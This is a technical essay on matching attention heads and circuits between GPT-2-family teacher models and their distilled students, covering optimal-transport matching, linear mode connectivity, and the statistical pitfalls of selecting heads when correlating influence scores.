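*Interpretability in the Wild* found two heads in GPT-2, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, that lower the score of the correct name in the indirect object task. These "negative name movers" attend to names just as the name movers do. To see what each head copies, the researchers passed the vector for a name through the head's $W_VW_O$ and the model's final map, then checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. For the name movers, it was there more than 95 per cent of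 the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. For the negative name movers, the figure was 98 per cent after the researchers flipped the sign of the weights.

The same two heads appear in *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), which studied prompts where a false statement competes with a fact the model has learned. They accounted for about 70 per cent of the total effect against the false answer. They attended to the false answer itself, as did the heads that promote it. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found that the heads favouring the fact work by suppressing the false answer.

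Similar patterns can also have different causes. Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the attention sink in GPT-2 to three parts working together, including a learned bias in the queries. Other models develop sinks without this bias, so a different mechanism must produce the pattern in their heads.

Two heads can score high over the whole pattern and still differ in the attention that matters for the task. The indirect object task depends on where the last token attends, which is one row of the pattern, but cosine similarity and Pearson correlation pool all the rows. *What Survives Distillation?* found DistilGPT-2 heads whose patterns correlated moderately or strongly with those of GPT-2's name movers, but none of them attended selectively to the correct name.

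The copying test takes little compute and supplements pattern similarity. Its result, like an attention pattern, is defined over tokens, so researchers can compare it across networks with the same vocabulary. Two heads that attend to the same tokens and also raise the same tokens' scores are much better candidates for a shared mechanism, but researchers still need an ablation to find out whether either network relies on them.

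## Finding the best matching between two sets of components

Matching heads requires a rule as well as a score for each pair, and two rules applied to the same scores can give different answers about which teacher heads have a counterpart in the student. Every rule starts from a similarity matrix, which has a row for each component of one network and a column for each component of the other. The entries can be any pairwise score, such as the correlation between two attention patterns. A matching algorithm then selects the entries with the highest possible total, subject to limits on how many it may select from each row and column.

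### Three teacher heads and two student heads

Suppose the table for a small teacher and student looks like this:

| | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| T2 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| T3 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each teacher head with the student head most similar to it, regardless of the other pairs. T1 and T2 are both matched to S1, and T3 is matched to S2, for an average similarity of 0.82. Bali and colleagues matched heads between training runs this way, and Haskins and Adams did the same between teacher and student.

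One-to-one matching uses each head at most once. The best pairing here is T1 with S1 and T3 with S2, for a total similarity of 1.60, which leaves T2 without a partner. This table has only six possible pairings, but with more heads there are soon too many to check. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without checking them all. It converts similarities to dissimilarities, adds dummy heads if the two sets differ in size, and subtracts constants from whole rows and columns. A complete pairing uses every row and column exactly once, so each subtraction changes the total of every pairing by the same amount and does not affect their ranking. Once the table has no negative entries and contains a complete pairing made up of zeros, no other pairing can have a lower total. The running time grows with the cube of the number of components.

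The second-best matching, T2 with S1 and T3 with S2, totals 1.55. The conclusion that the student kept T1 and lost T2 therefore depends on a difference of 0.05, which another set of prompts could reverse.

Soft matching allows fractions. Each teacher head sends out a third of the total weight, and each student head takes in half of it. With $s_{ij}$ the similarity of teacher head $i$ and student head $j$, and $P_{ij}$ the weight sent from one to the other, the task is

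$$\max_P \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,s_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j P_{ij}=\tfrac13,\quad \sum_i P_{ij}=\tfrac12,\quad P_{ij}\ge 0.$$

Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem, after the task of shipping goods between warehouses as cheaply as possible. The solution is

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1/6&1/6\\1/3&0\\0&1/3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{score}=\frac{0.90+0.60}{6}+\frac{0.85+0.70}{3}=0.77.$$

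Although T1 has the highest similarity in the table, the plan splits T1 and keeps T2 whole because moving weight from S1 to S2 reduces the total similarity by only 0.30 per unit for T1, compared with 0.55 for T2.

| Rule | T1 | T2 | T3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | S1 | S1 | S2 | 0.82 |
| One-to-one | S1 | no partner | S2 | 0.80 |
| Soft matching | half S1, half S2 | S1 | S2 | 0.77 |

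Nearest-neighbour matching is appropriate if the student merged T1 and T2, and one-to-one matching is appropriate if it dropped one of them. The similarities alone are not enough to determine which happened.

### Unequal numbers and missing partners

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, compared the first two rules by training four copies of an image classifier from different random starts and correlating the units of each layer over the same images. Both rules gave most units the same partner, especially units with high correlations. Where the rules differed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that one network may use six units for faces where another uses five, so the sixth ends up with an almost unrelated partner. Some units had no good partner under either rule. In the first layer, nearest-neighbour correlations ranged from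 close to 1 down to about 0.3.

Nearest-neighbour matching has a different fault, which *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) illustrates with three small networks. X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, while Z has six units that reproduce all of X and all of Y. Matching either X or Y to Z scores 1, although X and Y score 0 with each other. One-to-one matching gives the same scores. Under both rules, a wide network will look similar to almost any smaller one. The nearest-neighbour score also depends on direction, because matching Z to X scores only 0.5. Soft matching scores 0.5 in both directions, since half of Z's weight has to go to units in X that are unlike the ones being matched. Soft matching reduces to one-to-one matching when the two networks have the same number of units.

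All of these rules assume that single units are worth comparing. Khosla and Williams tested this by gradually rotating one network's activations, which blends its units together but preserves their overall geometry. The soft matching score fell as the rotation grew for image networks with different seeds, architectures and training data, so their individual units match better than chance.

Soft matching doesn't need to split any heads when it compares GPT-2 with its student, DistilGPT-2. GPT-2 has twice as many heads, so there is always an optimal plan that matches exactly two whole teacher heads to each student head. Matching two to one is a strong assumption, because the student may have merged some functions and dropped others.

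In *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026) match only a chosen share of the weight instead of all of it. In the three-head example, leaving a sixth of the weight unmatched pairs T1 entirely with S1 and leaves half of T2 without a partner. Their simulations compared a 100-unit reference network with two candidates. The first had all 100 of those units plus 60 noise units, and the second had 80 of them plus 20 others. Ordinary soft matching scored the second candidate higher (0.415 to 0.339) because it had to match the noise units too. Partial matching scored the first higher (0.715 to 0.645).

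Deciding what share of the components to match takes judgement. Kapoor and colleagues plot the matching cost against the share left out and choose the share at the sharpest bend in the curve, but they warn that some curves have no clear bend. They also checked the result on two image classifiers trained from different starts. For units in the top and bottom tenths of matches, they synthesised the image that most excites each unit. The images within each pair were nearly identical in the top tenth and differed in the bottom tenth. This check is stronger evidence than the matching score because the algorithm did not use these images to choose the pairs.

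Merged functions are harder to detect than any of these rules suggests. Suppose a student head's output is an equal blend of two unrelated teacher heads, with outputs $u$ and $v$ of length 1 at right angles. Its cosine with each of them is

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{u+v}{\sqrt2},\,u\right)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx0.71.$$

A complete merger of unrelated functions therefore looks like two mediocre matches. Conversely, if the scores in the example are cosines, the similarity of T1 and T2 to each other must be at least

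$$0.90\times0.85-\sqrt{1-0.90^2}\,\sqrt{1-0.85^2}=0.54.$$

Two teacher heads that both closely resemble S1 must also resemble each other, so they may have been near-duplicates in the teacher. A better test for a merger is to predict the student head from several teacher heads at once. Li and colleagues did something similar for units, using a regression that favours few predictors. Matching can also fail without a merger. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) points out that two networks can arrange the same features differently across their units, and unit-by-unit matching can miss this.

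### Networks of different depth

Depth adds a second matching problem, because the layers need partners as well. Haskins and Adams found that head 4 in layer 4 of GPT-2 and head 4 in layer 2 of DistilGPT-2 both track number sequences. A search restricted to equal layer numbers would miss this pair. (The same head number at half the depth is also what copying every other layer would produce.)

Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, match both the layers and the units of two networks. They first soft-match units between every pair of layers, one from each network, which gives a matching cost for each pair. They then use these costs in a second soft matching, which sets how much of each layer corresponds to each layer of the other network. To score the result, they reconstruct one network's activations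 from the other's and correlate the reconstruction with the real activations on held-out prompts.

Between Llama-3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, the score was 0.558, compared with 0.505 when each layer had only its single best partner. Early layers matched early layers and late ones matched late ones, though the method doesn't require this order. The scores are only weak evidence for this order. When Shah and Khosla shuffled which layers went together but still matched the units within each pair, the score was 0.510. Across six pairs of language models, the original layer matching scored only 0.009 to 0.048 higher than the shuffled one. In four of the six, even the shuffled matching scored higher than using only the single best partner, so much of the gain probably comes from blending several layers.

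The plan must also give all layers in the same network equal weight. With 12 teacher layers and 6 student layers, each student layer is matched to two teacher layers' worth of weight. This would suit a student trained as in *Knowledge Distillation from Internal Representations* (2019), where the loss pushes each student layer to compress two teacher layers. DistilBERT's loss did not push its layers to do this.

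### Matching weights layer by layer

A researcher can also match two networks without running them on any data, by comparing their weights. The best-known method comes from Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*. They reorder network B's hidden units so that its weights come as close as possible to network A's. For a plain network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$, they look for the permutation matrices $P_1,\dots,P_{L-1}$ that maximise

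$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\bigl\langle W_\ell^A,\;P_{\ell-1}^\top W_\ell^B P_\ell\bigr\rangle,\qquad P_0=P_L=I,$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying two matrices entry by entry and adding up. Each permutation appears in two terms, because reordering a layer's units changes both the weights that enter it and the weights that leave it. The best order for one layer thus depends on its neighbours. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the exact optimum is NP-hard for networks with more than two weight matrices, so they approximate it:

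1. Start with B's units in their original order.
2. Take one layer and hold the order of all the others fixed. For every unit in B and every unit in A, multiply their incoming weights together and sum, do the same with their outgoing weights, and add the two results. This gives a similarity matrix.
3. Solve that matrix as a one-to-one matching and reorder the layer accordingly.
4. Go through the other layers in random order, and repeat until nothing changes.

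The procedure always stops, usually within seconds or minutes, but it may not find the best solution. Matching units by their activations worked about as well in the paper's tests. A third method, which learns the permutation by training against the task's loss, did slightly better but required far more computation.

### Walking from one network to the other

To judge an alignment, researchers average the weights of the two networks in varying proportions and watch the loss. Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the two sets of weights, $\pi(\theta_B)$ the reordered version of the second, and $\mathcal L$ the loss. The barrier is the largest rise above the straight line between the two endpoint losses:

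$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Bigl[\mathcal L\bigl((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\,\pi(\theta_B)\bigr)-(1-\lambda)\mathcal L(\theta_A)-\lambda\mathcal L(\theta_B)\Bigr].$$

If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected. The following example shows why the units need to be aligned first. Suppose network A computes $\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)$ with two hidden units, one for each input, and B is the same network with its units swapped. A's output weights are 1 and −1, and B's are −1 and 1. Averaging the two networks gives output weights of zero, so the network halfway between them returns zero for every input, even though A and B compute the same function. If we swap B's units back before averaging, the average is A.

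Ainsworth and colleagues reached a barrier of zero with trained networks on handwritten digits. They also reached zero on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using widened versions of ResNet-20, a standard image network. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, alignment lowered the barrier by 67 per cent. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) note in *BUMP* that the zero barriers required networks 16 to 32 times wider than the standard one. In their own experiments, the barriers at the standard width and at twice that width stayed large after alignment.

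A high barrier is hard to interpret because the search may have missed a good ordering, or there may be none to find. A three-layer network with 512 units per layer has about $10^{3498}$ equivalent orderings, so a search can easily miss a good one. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions that no permutation can connect linearly, so the architecture does not guarantee a low barrier. Whether the barrier is low depends on which solutions training tends to find.

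### What transformers need beyond permutations

In a transformer, the coordinates inside each head and those of the residual stream can also change without affecting the output, so the alignment has to find more than an order. Zhang and colleagues deal with the coordinates inside a head. For a head in A and its partner in B, they seek the rotation $R$ that minimises

$$\lVert W_Q^A-W_Q^BR\rVert^2+\lVert W_K^A-W_K^BR\rVert^2.$$

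The rotation $R$ that best aligns the query and key weights can be computed exactly. It is $R=UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $(W_Q^B)^\top W_Q^A+(W_K^B)^\top W_K^A$. A second rotation, computed the same way, aligns the value and output weights. Bias terms add similar products to the matrices being decomposed.

The gains from this step alone were uneven. When Zhang and colleagues averaged two vision transformers, matching raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 7.60 to 10.22 per cent, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. With a stronger merging method, it raised accuracy from 32.08 to 32.50 per cent. Among language models fine-tuned to find names in text, matching raised the merged DeBERTa model's score on new data from 10.80 to 23.30 but left RoBERTa's almost unchanged. The formula pairs each head with the head of the same number, which is reasonable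 for models fine-tuned from one checkpoint but not for networks with different random starts.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* aligns the whole network. It first folds the normalisation gains into the neighbouring weights, then finds the single orthogonal matrix $Q$ that best maps B's residual stream onto A's. With both networks in common coordinates, the Hungarian algorithm pairs the heads in each layer at a cost of

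$$C_{ij}=\lVert W_{QK,i}^A-Q^\top W_{QK,j}^BQ\rVert^2+\lVert W_{OV,i}^A-Q^\top W_{OV,j}^BQ\rVert^2.$$

The method matches attention heads by comparing what each head attends to and what it copies, and the coordinates inside the head don't affect this comparison. A similar step matches the hidden units of the MLPs. An optional last stage, learned matching, adjusts the alignment by gradient descent to lower the loss of networks near the midpoint between the two models.

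The paper tested this on small vision transformers and on two six-layer GPT-2-style models trained from scratch on books. The figures below are loss barriers.

| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, residual stream only permuted | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
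| Learned, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Assuming the usual natural-log loss, a barrier of 4.35 means the typical probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of 77, compared with a factor of 1.5 for a barrier of 0.41. Rotating the residual stream accounts for most of the difference between the last two rows, so permutations alone are too narrow for transformers.

Learned matching barely changed the pairing of heads that weight matching had set, and mainly refined $Q$. In the language models, nearly the same head pairing therefore occurred with barriers of 1.57 and 0.41. The barrier measures how well the two networks fit together as a whole and doesn't separately measure the quality of the head pairing.

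Later work has extended the method to much larger models. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, change the coordinates of both networks to put them on a shared path, whereas earlier methods changed only one network's. They keep the head pairing from weight matching fixed. Their barriers were near zero for language models of 160 million parameters and small for models with billions. A large vision transformer stayed above 69 per cent accuracy on ImageNet along the whole path. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) adds a matching step for experts, the alternative MLPs that some models choose between for each token. However, *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) still found a substantial barrier between some transformers after the earlier alignment, and lowered it by allowing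 the path one bend.

### What a low barrier establishes

A barrier of zero after alignment shows that two networks' weights lie in the same low-loss region, at least along the line between them. Alignment doesn't change what a network computes, so this is a fact about the solutions that training found. However, Kiss and colleagues moved wide ResNet-20 models in random directions, each as far as the distance to its aligned partner, and accuracy hardly changed along the way. Low loss over that distance is therefore unremarkable in itself in very wide networks. They found more specific evidence by moving each model a tenth of the way towards its aligned partner, which raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. The same step towards an unaligned partner lowered it by 0.07, and a step in a random direction made no difference.

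A low barrier may also be evidence that two networks have similar mechanisms. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) examines whether low-loss paths can join image classifiers that rely on different properties of the input, such as an object's shape or its background. According to the survey *Deep Model Fusion* (2023), that paper found that curved low-loss paths join such classifiers but straight ones do not. A straight low-loss path is therefore evidence that two networks use similar properties of the input, and a path that has to curve is weaker evidence. But a "mechanism" in this sense is much coarser than a circuit, since two language models can both use the names in a sentence and still process them with different heads.

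A barrier can also be zero when the circuits differ. Suppose networks A and B each have a head in layer 8 and a head in layer 10, and both heads attend to the correct name and read the same information from it. In A, only the layer 8 head writes the name to the output, and in B only the layer 10 head does. If the networks differ only in these heads' output matrices, averaging their weights gives a network in which both heads write at half strength, and their combined direct contribution to the correct answer is unchanged. Ablation would still identify a different head in each original network. Matching within layers cannot remove this difference, and previous-token heads do form in different layers across seeds.

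The average loss can hide the failure of a rare behaviour. Suppose a circuit matters for one token in 10,000, and the midpoint network lacks it, which adds 3 to the loss on those tokens. The average loss rises by 0.0003, too little to appear in the table above. Measuring the barrier on the task, for example on indirect object sentences, would reveal the failure. But even a low barrier on the task would show only that the midpoint network can do it, not which components do it in either original network.

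A low barrier is even weaker evidence when the student began as a copy of the teacher. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that networks that share the early part of their training can also connect linearly without alignment. A teacher and a descendant with the same architecture may well have a low barrier for that reason.

Most students, however, have a different architecture from their teacher, and then the test works only partly or not at all. Unequal width is the milder case. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* embedded a vision transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream into the 512 dimensions of another without changing its function. The loss along the path between them still rose noticeably near the smaller network. The paper obtained zero-loss interpolation only by restricting the mixture to weightings that favour the larger network, which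 does not connect the two endpoints.

The weights of two networks with different depths cannot be linearly interpolated directly. For example, half of GPT-2's layers have no counterpart in DistilGPT-2 to average with. A researcher could add six layers to DistilGPT-2 that contribute nothing to the residual stream, which would leave its function unchanged. But deciding where to insert them already assumes a correspondence between the layers.

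## How the choice of components changes the result

Even when every head has a partner, a researcher still has to decide which pairs to count. Most of GPT-2's 144 heads do little on any one task. Dropping these idle heads can sharply lower the correlation between two networks' influence scores, and some selection rules give unrelated networks a strong negative correlation. Keeping every pair can hide complete disagreement among the active heads if there are enough idle ones, which match simply because they have little influence.

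### Keeping one network's most influential heads

Let $x$ be the influence score of a teacher head and $y$ that of its partner in the student. Rescale both to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over all pairs, and let $r$ be their correlation. If the relationship is a straight line with the same amount of scatter everywhere, then

$$y = r\,x + e,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(e)=1-r^2.$$

Now suppose the researcher keeps only the pairs in which the teacher head scores highly. Let $u$ be the standard deviation of $x$ among the kept pairs divided by its standard deviation among all pairs. The selection depended on $x$ alone, so the line and the scatter around it stay the same, and only the spread of $x$ shrinks, from 1 to $u$. The covariance of $x$ and $y$ becomes $ru^2$, and the variance of $y$ becomes $r^2u^2+1-r^2$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the new correlation:

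$$r'=\frac{ru^2}{u\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}.$$

For a normal distribution, the top tenth starts 1.28 standard deviations above the mean and has $u\approx0.41$. A correlation of 0.80 over all heads then falls to

$$r'=\frac{0.80\times0.41}{\sqrt{1-0.64+0.64\times0.41^2}}\approx0.48.$$

The correlation falls because the scatter is now large compared with the remaining spread. The networks are the same as before, and so is the slope of the line, which gives the expected difference in student influence for a given difference in teacher influence. The slope is therefore useful to report beside $r$.

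| Heads kept | $u$ | $r=0.50$ becomes | $r=0.80$ becomes | $r=0.95$ becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 90% | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Top 50% | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Top 10% | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.78 |

Psychologists call this range restriction. They meet it when an employer wants to know whether a test predicts job performance but has performance records only for the people it hired. According to Le and Schmidt (2006), in *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Pearson noticed the problem in 1903, and Thorndike published three correction equations in 1949. Sackett and Yang reviewed the many ways in which selection can restrict a sample in 2000. The most widely used correction, Thorndike's Case II, is the formula above solved for $r$:

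$$r=\frac{r'}{\sqrt{u^2+r'^2-u^2r'^2}}.$$

The direct formula corrects the correlation from 0.48 back to 0.80, but it applies only to direct selection, where researchers pick heads by the same score they correlate. Researchers may instead pick heads because they belong to a published circuit or have a recognisable attention pattern, which restricts the range of influence scores indirectly. Le and Schmidt report that applying the direct formula to indirect selection typically underestimates the full correlation substantially. Thorndike's Case III corrects for indirect selection, but it requires data on the variable used to select the heads.

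Selecting the top tenth of 144 heads also leaves only 14, and with 14 pairs a correlation of 0.48 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.81. Correlations of 0.80 over all heads and 0.48 over the top 14 are therefore not evidence that the important heads behave differently from the rest.

### Selecting on both networks

Selecting on both networks, for instance by keeping every head that belongs to either network's circuit, distorts the comparison more than selecting on the teacher alone, even though it may seem fairer. If two networks have nothing in common, and the influence scores of paired heads are independent and normally distributed, then keeping each pair in which either head is in the top tenth of its own network retains 19 per cent of the pairs. The correlation among those pairs is about −0.62.

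The negative correlation comes entirely from the rule. Only one kept pair in 19 has two high-scoring heads. In the others, one head has a high score and its partner usually has an ordinary one, and the rule excludes the pairs with two low scores that would balance them. This is Berkson's paradox. Ranking pairs by their average score is slightly worse, because a head with a low score is included only if its partner has a very high one.

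| Pairs kept | Unrelated networks | Networks that correlate at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.80 |
| Top tenth in the teacher | 0 | 0.48 |
| Top tenth in both | 0 | 0.43 |
| Top tenth in either | −0.62 | 0.17 |
| Top tenth by average score | −0.71 | 0.21 |

These figures all assume normally distributed scores. Under the "either" rule, a correlation of 0.17 would indicate close agreement, though most readers would take it to mean almost none. Requiring a high score in both networks avoids the spurious negative correlation, but it leaves only one or two of 144 pairs if the networks are unrelated. Selecting on the teacher alone is the easiest rule to interpret, but it ignores heads that only the student relies on, so it helps to add a second analysis that selects on the student alone.

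### When a few heads carry the correlation

Because the size of the effect is known, one can try to correct for it. Gross and Fleischman, in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, state that the correction is exact when the regression of $y$ on $x$ is linear with the same scatter at every $x$, and selection depends on $x$ alone.

Johnson, Deary and Bouchard (2017) found in *Have Standard Formulas Correcting Correlations for Range Restriction been Adequately Tested?* that the correction is sensitive even to mild departures from normality. A representative sample of 1,208 Scottish children born in 1936 had taken cognitive tests, and researchers recruited some of them again at age 77, so Johnson and colleagues could correct the correlations in the smaller group and check them against the full sample. The corrected values did not match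 well, which they attributed to small deviations in skew and kurtosis (how lopsided a distribution is and how heavy its tails are). They got very similar results when they simulated selection on 42 cognitive tests from a study of twins reared apart.

Influence scores are much further from normally distributed than cognitive test scores are. Haskins and Adams ablated the roughly one thousand components of Llama-3.1-8B one at a time on number sequences, and only two of the ablations lowered performance by 20 per cent or more. Removing either the layer 0 MLP or the layer 1 MLP destroyed performance completely. The same was true in the student.

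Selecting only the top heads can lower or raise the correlation, depending on how the scores are distributed. In a normal distribution, the top tenth has much less spread than the whole set, so the formula predicts a lower correlation. In an exponential distribution, the top tenth has the same spread as the whole set, so $u=1$ and the formula predicts no change. If most scores are close to zero and a few are large, the top group can have more spread than the whole set, and the formula then predicts a higher correlation.

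An invented example shows how wrong this can be. Suppose 134 of 144 pairs have influence close to zero in both networks, with tiny differences that mean nothing. The other ten are active in both networks, with mean influence 0.6 and standard deviation 0.2. Among these ten, the teacher's scores and the student's are uncorrelated. With $p=10/144$ the share of active pairs, the correlation over all pairs is

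$$r=\frac{(1-p)\times0.6^2}{(1-p)\times0.6^2+0.2^2}=0.89.$$

Here $u$ is 1.24, so the formula predicts a correlation of 0.93 among the active pairs, but the true value is 0. The formula also fails in the other direction. It converts a correlation of 0 among the active heads to 0 over all heads, but the true value is 0.89.

Both correlations are correct. The 0.89 arises because the same ten heads matter in both networks, which is a real finding about the two circuits, but it doesn't show whether those ten heads rank in the same order of importance in both. A single head can produce a similarly high correlation. If 143 pairs have unrelated scores with a standard deviation of 0.02 around zero and one pair scores 1 in both networks, the correlation is 0.95, and it falls to about zero when that pair is removed.

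*Circuit Distillation* uses rank correlations, which limit the influence of a few large scores but give the order of the idle heads as much weight as the order of the active ones. In the example with ten active pairs, the rank correlation over all 144 is only about 0.19, because meaningless differences among the 134 idle pairs dominate it. The same data can give a correlation of 0.89, 0.19 or 0, and a scatter plot of the 144 points would show why.

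### An average over mostly idle pairs

The matched-pair average that Haskins and Adams use, which they call an alignment score, includes every teacher component, so selection does not affect it. The idle pairs do. For a network $m$, let $\Delta_m$ be its average logit difference on the task and $\Delta_{m\setminus c}$ the same average with component $c$ ablated. The influence score of $c$ is

$$I_m(c)=\frac{\max(0,\;\Delta_m-\Delta_{m\setminus c})}{\max_{c'}\max(0,\;\Delta_m-\Delta_{m\setminus c'})},$$

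so the most influential component in each network scores 1. Matching is by nearest neighbour, heads with heads and MLPs with MLPs. For heads, the similarity $S$ is the cosine between their average activations over the prompts. For MLPs, it compares the three main directions in which the activations vary. Number the matched pairs from 1 to $n$, and let $S_i$ be the similarity of pair $i$ and $g_i$ the gap between its two influence scores. The alignment score is

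$$A=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}S_i\,(1-g_i),$$

where $1-g_i$ is the influence factor.

The paper describes the measure as influence-weighted, but each pair counts equally in the average, however little it matters. Take 144 pairs with a similarity of 0.95 throughout. In 134 of them both components are inert, so there is no influence gap. In the other ten, one network relies heavily on the component and the other hardly does, a gap of 0.8. The score is

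$$A=\frac{134\times0.95+10\times0.95\times0.2}{144}=0.90.$$

The ten active pairs alone score 0.19. Even if their gap were 1, the largest possible, the overall score would be 0.88. With this many inert pairs, total disagreement on the active pairs lowers the overall score by at most 0.07.

The Llama pair comes close to this situation. On number sequences, ablating a component lowers performance by an average of 0.84 per cent in the teacher and 2.20 per cent in the student, and the largest drop in each model is 100 per cent. The rescaled influence scores therefore average about 0.01 and 0.02. Unless the matched components happen to be more influential than average, the average gap can hardly exceed 0.03 however they are paired, so the influence factor will be at least 0.97.

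The formula gives a component that harms performance an influence of zero, the same as one that does nothing. Haskins and Adams found such a harmful component in GPT-2, an MLP in layer 8 that pushes the output towards repeating the last number, but no counterpart in DistilGPT-2. The influence factor does not capture this difference. The formula also averages over teacher components, so it leaves out a student component that is not the nearest match for any teacher component, even if the student depends on it.

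Averaging activations over prompts before comparing them also affects the result. In the indirect object task, a name mover head's output depends on the name in the prompt. Averaging over many prompts removes most of this variation and leaves the part of the output that is common to all sentences of that form. Two heads could therefore have similar averages even if only one of them copies the right name.

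### What the alignment scores look like

Haskins and Adams computed the score for four tasks. The logit differences below come from separate samples of 100 prompts. A negative difference means the network gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the correct one.

| Task | Pair | Alignment | Teacher's logit difference | Student's logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Llama | 0.981 | 3.42 | 2.67 |
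| Number sequences | Llama | 0.978 | 3.54 | 3.91 |
| Number sequences | GPT-2 | 0.945 | 6.11 | 3.75 |
| Number-word sequences | GPT-2 | 0.940 | 3.81 | −1.64 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 | 0.918 | 3.26 | −0.29 |
| Number sequences | BERT | 0.887 | 1.17 | 0.49 |
| Indirect object | BERT | 0.880 | 5.27 | 3.69 |
| Number-word sequences | BERT | 0.841 | −0.13 | −1.31 |
| Number sequences | GPT-2 and DistilBERT | 0.765 | 6.11 | 0.49 |

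DistilGPT-2 fails the indirect object task, yet its alignment score with GPT-2 on that task is 0.918. DistilBERT performs the task well but scores only 0.880 with its own teacher. Haskins and Adams would not regard this as a fault, since they designed the score to measure something that performance does not, and they recommend it mainly for choosing between students that perform about equally well. That use is reasonable, but a score of 0.918 cannot mean that DistilGPT-2 has kept GPT-2's mechanism for the task, because whatever it has kept does not produce the right answer. Influence scores are also harder to interpret in a network that fails the task, where they measure which components make a wrong answer worse.

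The mismatched pair in the last row is the closest the table has to a null baseline. Since the influence factor cannot exceed 1, the average similarity in that pair must be at least 0.765, so the similarity measure probably gives high scores even to mismatched pairs. If we rescale so that 0.765 becomes zero, the score for GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 falls from 0.945 to 0.77. But one pair is weak evidence for a baseline, and the other tasks have no baseline.

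To validate the score, Haskins and Adams added random noise to the student's activations on number sequences. They raised the noise's standard deviation from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05, with five random seeds at each level. Alignment fell as the noise grew and levelled off near 0.2. They suggest that the student behaves randomly once alignment levels off, and that the remaining alignment comes from leftover structure or from a general tendency to favour particular tokens.

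The test confirms that the score falls when the whole student is damaged. The noise changes idle and active components alike, so it lowers the similarity of nearly every pair. The harder case is when the idle components still match and only the working ones differ, as in the invented example. Disrupting only the ten or so working components would test this directly. The plateau at 0.2 also does not indicate what unrelated networks score, because the only unrelated pair in the table, two undamaged networks, scores 0.765.

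Haskins and Adams also checked how much the score depends on their choices. They varied how they matched the components and whether they rescaled the influence scores by the largest score, the sum of the scores, or the square root of the sum of their squares. All the figures below are for number sequences with 100 prompts.

| Rescaling | Matching | GPT-2 pair | BERT pair | Llama pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
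| Largest score | Nearest neighbour | 0.865 | 0.809 | 0.938 |
| Largest score | One-to-one | 0.893 | 0.835 | 0.943 |
| Largest score | Soft, top five | 0.812 | 0.756 | 0.905 |
| Sum | Nearest neighbour | 0.937 | 0.831 | 0.966 |
| Sum | One-to-one | 0.948 | 0.852 | 0.966 |
| Sum | Soft, top five | 0.893 | 0.769 | 0.956 |
| Root of squares | Nearest neighbour | 0.918 | 0.823 | 0.960 |
| Root of squares | One-to-one | 0.924 | 0.844 | 0.955 |
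| Root of squares | Soft, top five | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.946 |

The GPT-2 pair's score ranges from 0.812 to 0.948, and its highest value is above the Llama pair's baseline of 0.938. Haskins and Adams reply that Llama comes first, GPT-2 second and BERT third in every variant. This is some reassurance when comparing pairs as different as these. But three pairs can only be ranked in six ways, and the variants share the same activations, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The agreement also does not show that the ranking would hold for two candidate students with scores of 0.93 and 0.94.

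The number of prompts may matter as much as the variant. The first row uses the paper's standard method and gives 0.865 for GPT-2 with 100 prompts. The main result for the same pair and task uses 384 prompts and is 0.945, with a published confidence interval of only 0.9445 to 0.9457. Averaging over more prompts reduces noise, which would raise the cosines, but other differences between the two runs could also contribute. Until someone explains the gap of 0.08, it is risky to compare scores across tasks with different numbers of prompts, as the table of main results does.

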